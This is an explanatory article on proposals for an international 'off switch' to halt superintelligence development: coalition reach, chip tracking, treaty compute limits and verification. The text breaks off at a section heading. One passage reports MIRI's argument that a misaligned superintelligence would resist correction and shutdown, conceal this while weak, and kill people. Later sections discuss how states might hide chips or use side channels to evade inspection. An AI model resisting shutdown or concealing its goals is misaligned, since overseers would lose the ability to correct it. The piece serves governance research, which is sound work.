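# When an international AI off switch could prevent extinction from superintelligence: reach, enforcement and timely use

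## What an AI off switch is and what it would have to do

In debates about international AI policy, an off switch is the set of agreements, institutions and physical controls that would let governments stop the development of artificial superintelligence worldwide. Nobody has built one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has been asking for one since 2024. In a briefing that September, MIRI (2024) said an off switch can prevent human extinction only if it reaches far enough and governments use it "to shut down development in time". MIRI added that, to survive, humanity will also have to stop treating AI as an international rivalry.

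MIRI later revised its 2024 briefing as *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, keeping the condition word for word. The 2024 version described the switch as whatever systems a future ban would need. In the revision, the switch must "effectively and durably enforce restrictions on AI development and deployment", which allows measures short of a ban, covers the use of finished models, and requires the restrictions to last. MIRI also changed its forecast slightly. In 2024 it would have been surprised if superintelligence were still several decades away, while in the revision it would be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty years away, but not if it were two or five.

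### Superintelligence and the argument about extinction

MIRI defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. An AI that only equals good professionals at most office work falls well short. MIRI's position statement *The Problem* illustrates the lower bound for ASI with a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

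The systems that might lead to superintelligence are neural networks, which are enormous collections of numbers called weights. Engineers don't write the weights by hand. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well on its examples and tasks. The processing power this takes is called compute. For frontier models, the most advanced of their day, it comes from many thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job is called inference, and a single copy needs only a small fraction of the chips that training needed. If training stopped, anyone with an existing model's weights and enough chips to run it could therefore still use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that a halt cover dangerous deployment as well as training.

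Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI splits it into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it exactly as specified, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt a chosen goal at all. MIRI considers both problems unsolved and inner alignment the more fundamental one.

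MIRI argues that ASI built with present methods would kill everyone. In its account, AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computer hardware is faster than neurons, developers can always add more of it, and AI systems can help to improve their successors. A system that completes long, difficult projects has to keep steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, which is all MIRI means by having a goal. Training shapes observable behaviour but gives developers no way to install a chosen goal or check which one the system has. The system will therefore probably end up pursuing some unintended proxy, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who like junk food. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable enough system would resist correction and shutdown, and would conceal this while it was still weak. It would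 kill people to remove a possible rival, or as a side effect of using the land, air and energy they live on. Developers could not learn from the failure, because nobody would survive it. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

If a misaligned ASI would evade shutdown, an off switch would be of little use once the ASI exists. Governments would have to use the switch earlier, on the laboratories and chips that could produce such a system.

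Many researchers put the risk far lower. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to its *FAQ*, the median answer for extinction or something like it was 5%, with 10% on one of the four wordings. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and 3% named existential risk. That figure reflects priorities, since somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily worry more about misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected forecasts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if progress is rapid. Extinction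 is a harsher outcome, so its probability should be lower still. But opinions vary widely. In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

Some critics reject the reasoning itself. One commenter under MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, who put the risk this century below 20%, objected that the argument relies on analogies and yields no new predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Defenders replied that an endpoint can be easier to forecast than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to forecast than the weather two months from now. Another reader answered that people who forecast the climate in 2100 also make forecasts for 2040.

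The switch can also be useful to people who think extinction unlikely. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may see no reason to stop AI development now but still want the ability to stop later if the evidence changes, and the machinery could take years to build. Barnett and Scher call for preserving that option, whatever one thinks of the odds. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) likewise counts the ability to restrain development among three things that safe progress depends on. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself. The switch also matters for smaller disasters. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts judged that, without action, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, meaning over a million deaths, over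 $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Cyberattacks and weapons development were among their top priorities, and an ability to withdraw a model quickly would help with both.

An off switch also has drawbacks. A false alarm would delay AI's benefits, which matters to anyone who expects AI to do mostly good. Barnett and Scher concede that somebody could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce that risk. A sceptic may also suspect that the switch is a first step towards a permanent shutdown. MIRI openly stated in 2024 that its objective was to shut down frontier development worldwide, and it called the off switch "a less dramatic request".

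### Kill switch, off switch and halt

Companies that talk about a kill switch usually mean a way to stop one AI system, or one customer's systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product sold by Salesforce that can halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Unplugging one machine would not stop even a single strong system, because such systems run across many computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped system fast enough.

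An off switch is a standing capacity to stop AI development across all companies and countries. Barnett and Scher define it as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" needed to halt on demand. The authority in charge might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI acknowledged that the name is misleading, because building the switch gives governments the ability to impose strict limits if they want to but does not itself shut anything down. Usage varies. *Taking control* (2023) uses "kill switch" for an international body's emergency power to halt AI development, which is much closer to MIRI's off switch than to Salesforce's products.

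The halt is the use of that capacity to enforce a worldwide stop to frontier development. Barnett and Scher divide it into an emergency response to any immediate danger, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium that could last decades. The emergency stage is unnecessary if governments act before an emergency. Barnett and Scher also envisage levels of use that differ in how long the stop lasts and which activities are forbidden, so that a government facing terrorist misuse of one model would not have to stop the whole field.

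### The parts of the switch

In MIRI's description of an off switch, governments would identify the relevant actors, track the relevant hardware, and restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured locations. They would also prepare the protocols, plans and chain of command for a shutdown decision.

These depend on one another. An order to stop reaches only the developers the authority knows about, and a list of developers goes out of date unless somebody also knows where the chips are. Confining advanced work to a few sites makes inspection manageable, because a large cluster of chips anywhere else is then suspect. The protocols and chain of command are meant to make the response fast. MIRI expects that without them, organisational confusion, jurisdictional disputes and legal challenges would delay any response.

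The off switch has not been worked out in much detail. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher still listed its detailed design as an open research question, along with who should control it and which components need to be built well in advance. MIRI's 2025 draft international agreement fills in some of the detail. Past bans offer limited help. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, but point out that the banned technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful, commercially and militarily, until the point where progress must stop. The chips used to develop dangerous AI also have harmless uses, which makes violations harder to tell from ordinary business.

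### What "only if" requires

"Only if" marks a necessary condition, so a switch fails if it has too little reach or if governments use it too late. A switch with enough reach, used promptly, might still fail.

A little notation makes the requirements easier to see. Suppose each developer *i* would reach ASI at date T(*i*) if nobody intervened. Let H be the date on which a halt begins, and S the date by which the world knows how to build ASI safely. If MIRI is right that any ASI built before S kills everyone, a halt prevents extinction only if:

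- H comes before the earliest T(*i*);
- T(*i*) comes after S for every developer the halt leaves out;
- every developer the halt covers stays stopped until S.

An off switch needs reach, meaning that it must cover every capable developer. A halt that covers nineteen of twenty only postpones the danger until the last one builds superintelligence. The delay may still be valuable. Barnett and Scher discuss a halt within the United States alone, which would use the American lead over other countries to negotiate a wider one, though they do not expect that arrangement to be stable for long.

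Timely use requires H to come before the earliest T(*i*) by some margin, not just before it, because nobody knows T(*i*) and an order takes time to carry out. MIRI adds that economies may come to depend on AI, which would make stopping more expensive with every year of delay. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of the Barnett and Scher agenda, warns that there is no guarantee of a visible accident before the catastrophe to tell governments when to act.

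A halt reaches only the activity that other parties can detect and stop, even in countries that have signed it. The slower detection is, the earlier enforcement must start. If inspectors need six months to find a hidden project, they must start looking when it is more than six months from ASI.

The 2024 sentence leaves out how long a halt must last. MIRI could easily see alignment taking multiple generations of researchers, so S may be decades away. Over that time, better algorithms would reduce the compute that dangerous work requires, every T(*i*) would move closer, and a halt that was adequate in its first year could let some of that work through by its tenth. The 2026 restatement makes duration an explicit requirement, saying that a stable moratorium must be "lasting, global, and enforceable".

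Meeting all of these conditions might still not be enough. Researchers could wrongly believe that they had solved alignment, or a developer could ignore the solution once the halt ended. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the plan they favour. A halt could also happen without a switch prepared in advance, for instance if a government racing to build ASI became alarmed and changed course. The case for preparing a switch is that an improvised halt would probably be slower and have more gaps.

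MIRI's remark about rivalry concerns whether states would agree to an off switch. MIRI argues that ASI is useless as a national weapon because it would destroy its builder along with everyone else, so no country gains by being first. That holds only if the builder cannot control the ASI. A government that expects to keep control has a reason to race, and will see a halt as giving up an advantage. The reach of an off switch therefore depends partly on how far the leaders of rival states accept that they could not control ASI, a question on which experts disagree.

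## Which countries and companies a halt must cover

A halt that covers only some developers delays AI progress only until the next-best developer catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, estimates how long that would take. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper concludes that a halt must extend to all countries.

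The leader's lead over its nearest rival gives a rough estimate of how long ASI would be delayed if only the leader stopped. It is only rough because the lead measures how long the rival needs to match today's best model, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far that model is from ASI. Suppose an American company would have built ASI in three years and its nearest Chinese rival is six months behind. If the American company stops and the rival keeps its pace, ASI arrives in three and a half years. The delay will be longer if the rival was relying on the leader's work, and shorter if it can hire the leader's staff and buy its chips.

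A company that stops alone gains even less. In November 2025, Google's best model scored 154.0 and Anthropic's 149.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google's lead was equal to about three and a half months of progress.

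### How far behind the other developers are

Besides Epoch AI, two government bodies have measured the gap: CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, and UK AISI, its British counterpart. They typically find an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, then count the months between their releases. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Some comparisons are between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

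| Source and period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, overall | about 6 months |
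| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, cyberattack skills | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |

So Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months for a US-only stop still looks about right. But public benchmarks may make the followers look closer to the US than they are. GLM-5.2 roughly equalled the best US models on graduate-level science questions, but on a private CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42% against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

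Chinese AI models still seem to be more than a few weeks behind the best US ones, although the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led some people to conclude that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the top US models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, cited in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought the lag had shrunk from six to eight months to a couple of weeks. But hard mathematics and long autonomous tasks are probably better guides to progress towards ASI than web design, and Kimi K3 trailed the best US models on both. On the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder, it got about 39% right, while some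 US models came close to 90%. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got through 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best US models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

He added that "the months are denser now", and Epoch AI's figures suggest the same. Open-weight models lagged by four months in early 2026, which corresponded to 8 points on the index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months, so the frontier was apparently moving faster than usual. After a stop, the follower would have to cover that distance by its own efforts, which may take longer than the lag in release dates suggests.

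Reports from autumn 2026 differ on whether China's AI lag behind the US is shrinking or growing. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of around 3%, which can't be converted into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that some Chinese model would score 160 by March 2027, roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June 2026. This forecast implies that the lag is probably nine months or less, with a fair chance that it is longer.

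There is much less evidence for the estimate that everyone else is a "couple of years" behind. In Epoch AI's data, France's Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, a level OpenAI had passed eight months earlier. The score is very uncertain, and at the low end of its range Mistral would have been more than two years behind. The measurement is also a year and a half old. Since then, strong open-weight models have given newcomers a starting point only months behind the frontier, provided they have the chips and staff to develop them further. Anyone planning a US-China stop should probably not count on two years before a third country catches up.

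### The coalition in the draft agreement

Scher (2025) presented a draft of the treaty with 16 articles in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He modeled it partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers kept their weapons and other countries gave up building them in return for access to civilian nuclear power. The AI treaty instead offers access to existing, safe AI.

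The version published in November starts with the United States and China, the two leading powers. They agree to stop advancing AI towards superintelligence and become the first members of an Executive Council, which governs the agreement. Each may use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance, since neither would trust the other's word. The Council can later admit states that have significant power or special leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small because limits on training may need to change quickly, and a large body would be slow to agree.

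Other countries would then join the coalition without necessarily getting a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect most to do so willingly once they understand the risks. To encourage the rest, the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that still refuse.

This bargain is fairer than the nuclear one in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. But two governments would set limits for every other country's industry, which countries such as India or France might find hard to accept. Access to AI software is also a weak inducement, because a government can already download a good open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Access to large numbers of chips is worth more,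 and the coalition could withhold it.

### Other countries and companies that matter

A country can matter to a halt even if it has no leading AI company. In his talk, Scher pointed out that Nvidia designs many of the world's AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures key components, and ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that the factories need. He estimated, speculatively, that about three factories produce all the main processors in these chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore have to cooperate before anyone could count new chips or deny them to a state that refused to join. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing as a state.

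Countries with land, electricity and money for large data centres could host a project that its home government had banned. Chinese companies already rent American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a report that one firm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The Gulf states are also possible hosts because they have cheap energy and large state investment funds. Britain matters because Google DeepMind, though part of an American company, does much of its research in London.

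The number of companies matters too, because if Beijing stopped only the best-known laboratory, another could soon take its place. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones.

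A company might also respond to a ban by moving to a country outside the agreement. It could take its researchers and a copy of its weights, but not its data centres, so the new country would need thousands of advanced chips already in place or a supplier willing to send them. Most countries outside the agreement would not meet this condition, and a coalition could closely watch those that did.

### Whether the United States and China would be enough

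Scher and colleagues believe that a "very ASI-concerned coalition" led by the two powers could bring in every other potential developer, or suppress those that stayed out. Nobody has tried this, but American policy towards China gives some idea of what one power can do alone. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because US companies have become better at preventing distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one).

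Chinese developers have relied a good deal on distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. If American companies stopped developing more advanced models, their followers would have no newer models to learn from, and might take much longer to surpass the existing ones than they took to approach them.

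But this pressure has slowed the Chinese companies without stopping them, and after years of export controls they are still only months behind. While its larger model was delayed, Z.ai released a smaller one that it says matches models three or four times the size. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts attributed part of the companies' progress to greater efficiency.

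A coalition of the United States and China would have an easier task in most other countries, few of which have a large economy, their own chip industry or dozens of AI companies, as China does. At present, a state that one power cuts off can turn to the other. If both refused to supply chips, a holdout would have to rely on those it already had, smuggle more, or build an industry from scratch. The coalition would therefore not need every government's consent, as long as it controlled the supply of chips. Its chances look worse against a state that already has many chips installed, particularly one with nuclear weapons, since threatening it with force would be dangerous.

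The words "very ASI-concerned" also matter, because two governments that were only mildly worried might exempt their allies or let sanctions lapse when they became expensive. The nuclear precedent is mixed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea withdrew from it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions, but if MIRI is right, it could not survive even one country building ASI.

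Critics can reasonably doubt that any agreement will ever cover every country. The Montreal Protocol came to include every member of the United Nations, but much less money was at stake. Scher put the market for ozone-depleting chemicals at around $10 billion and the stock market value of Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. Comparing sales with a company's value exaggerates the difference, but he still thought the AI industry was more than ten times larger than the market for those chemicals.

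A halt arguably needs to cover only the developers that could build ASI before the world knows how to do so safely. Most governments have neither the chips nor the researchers, so their signatures would add little at first. Which countries can be left out depends on how long the halt has to last. If alignment takes five years, a country that is ten years from ASI can be left out, but if it takes generations, that country must eventually join or lose access to the necessary chips. Two powers could therefore start a halt, but they would have to extend it to other countries before better algorithms made those countries able to build ASI.

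## Finding AI chips and checking how they are used

To stop AI development, a coalition needs something it can count and inspect. Of the three inputs developers use, data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but compute comes from physical chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its proposals for checking AI agreements mainly around chips.

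The thousands of specialised chips needed for a frontier model are also expensive. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 cost around $300 million, not including the building and the electricity supply.

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. A state would struggle to copy this industry in secret. China is a partial exception because it has a growing chip industry of its own, and outsiders would find it very hard to count its output without Beijing's cooperation.

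### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty limits training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body could order a pause. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without approval.

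Many existing models exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be fatal. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A low limit also leaves some margin for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same FLOP. The technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

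To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored sites. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are and admit inspectors. The rule would affect few individuals, since hardly anyone owns $500,000 worth of AI chips.

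### How quickly a cluster reaches the limits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many in FP8, a format that uses 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Each H100 then contributes about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a run of F operations on N chips takes

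time in seconds = F / (N × 9.9 × 10^14).

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week and 10^24 in about two years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^26 in just under four months.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Deadline for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
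| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | year 2 |

The deadlines in the last column come from the draft treaty's plan for finding chips. Each is about as long as a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. An illegal run on 1,000 chips that began on the day the treaty took effect would therefore finish at about the time inspectors were due. Only the largest sites, which are the easiest to find, could finish well before their deadline.

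The times in the table are for a single run that works at the first attempt. They would double with 16-bit numbers, and a real project would also spend time on experiments, failed runs and further training, which would give other countries more time to notice. But a state with well-tested code might not need much longer than the times in the table. Inspectors who reached a hidden site of 10,000 chips a week after it started work would be too late to enforce the 10^24 limit, but could still prevent a run a hundred times larger. To enforce the lower limit, they would have to find the chips before anyone used them.

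### Locating the chips that already exist

Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. A hidden site with 10,000 would hold less than 0.1% of that total. Scher and colleagues reject the suggestion to monitor only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, however small their share of the total.

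Fortunately, most AI chips are in a small number of very large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size, heat and power lines, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Outside researchers can already do some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used satellite pictures to independently check what companies publish about their sites.

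Satellites are much less useful for finding smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, puts the power needs of a data centre with 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so a state could hide the chips in an ordinary data centre. Chips also do more work per watt every year, which makes a cluster with a given amount of computing power easier to conceal.

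Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, and searching for data centres only as a supplement. They add that more than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. China alone had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, along with 60 "intelligent computing centres" and 14 national supercomputing centres, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Inspectors who checked them one by one would probably spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips, including some that handle government secrets.

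The draft treaty would first require every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them. The authorities would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. If a company bought 2,000 chips and declared 1,500, inspectors would ask about the other 500. They would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, and visit sites with unexplained power use. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to hide a large data centre's power use.

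On the first day, officials would go to the biggest sites to stop anyone from removing chips. Governments could buy chips from owners who did not want to move them, and pay for broken ones too, because somebody might repair them. Police officers posing as buyers or sellers could catch black-market traders. The treaty's main text gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster, but the detailed plan allows two years to track down those with 16 to 100 chips, which seems more realistic.

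These methods work better when a government is looking for chips that private owners have hidden than when the government is hiding them itself. Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that the other had declared all its chips. Foreign inspectors could ask to visit suspicious sites and could check samples of the sales records, since even a secret military project probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start counting other countries' chips before any treaty exists, because a state that expects a treaty has a reason to hide chips early.

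### New chips and smuggled chips

New chips are easier to track because they come from few places. Under the draft treaty, monitoring would start at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and assembly until the chips reached a declared site. Factories that refused monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had watched them being destroyed. Treaty members would normally not supply chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty.

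The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent for monitoring factories. Under it, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of designated former missile plants for up to thirteen years and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles as they left. Chips are harder to check because they are small and weighing a vehicle doesn't show what the chips inside can do. But an inspector who looks inside a chip's package can distinguish current AI chips from phone chips by features such as very large amounts of fast memory.

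Chips already smuggled are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues guess that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have reached China illegally, but they don't explain how they got that range. Even 100,000 would be serious if a government could collect them, since together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, though, and the Chinese government could find them more easily than the US government could. The treaty would therefore rely on the Chinese government to declare chips that it had let its companies buy in breach of American law. An amnesty might help, but not with chips the government wanted to keep secret.

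American export controls already track some chips, and they changed several times in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, replaced a presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total processing power of the exports must not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, and applicants must list any remote users they expect to have in China and certain other countries. A treaty authority could later use the records that licensed exports leave, but those records would not cover smuggled chips.

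At the end of May, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned abroad. BIS (2026) presented November's rule on foreign data centres as a way to close that gap.

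Under that rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that operate as one system, so a provider can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between linked sites. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also introduced licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

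The rule's geographic scope is its most useful feature for a halt, because the United States is regulating chips in other countries long after their sale, and a coalition could do the same. But the rule depends on what exporters know about their customers and doesn't provide for inspections. Its threshold is about 47 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. It also restricts customers by nationality, regardless of how they use the chips, and lets American companies train models of any size, whereas a halt would have to limit them too.

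### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, and the same chips can run a model or train a new one.

One way to separate training from inference is to slow the connections between chips. In large-scale training, each group of chips typically works on its own share of the data, and the groups repeatedly exchange corrections to all the model's weights. Inference needs little more than text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, so that a group could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a larger training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and that inspectors would not need to see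 any code.

The limit would need to be combined with other checks. By the arithmetic above, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so chips with slow connections could do much of the work and send the results to a smaller group of chips that updates the weights. Scher and colleagues admit that new methods that make better use of inference would threaten their agreement.

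A state might also try to send data through hidden channels, for instance by varying a data centre's power use in a pattern that someone outside could read. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes tolerating a small leak rather than trying to block every bit. At 5,000 bits per second, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. Ordinary training across several sites must repeatedly exchange that much data, so such a channel would be too slow for it.

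Inspectors could also account for every hour of chip time. The operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors repeat a sample of them on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If the register is accurate, inspectors can calculate how many chip-hours remain unexplained and whether these would be enough for an illegal training run. Power meters help show how hard the chips were working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can distinguish training from other work if the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

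This accounting has to be very accurate at large sites. If inspectors can't explain 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. At a site with 1,000 chips, 1% is equivalent to ten chips, which would need more than three years to reach the same total.

If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle much more easily than they can tell what running chips are doing, since idle chips use little power and give off little heat. A halt could therefore begin before better checks are ready. But people would lose the AI services that ran on those chips, and governments would come under pressure to turn the chips back on. Good checks would mainly help during a long halt, by letting more of these services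 keep running and so reducing that pressure.

### Which checks exist in 2026

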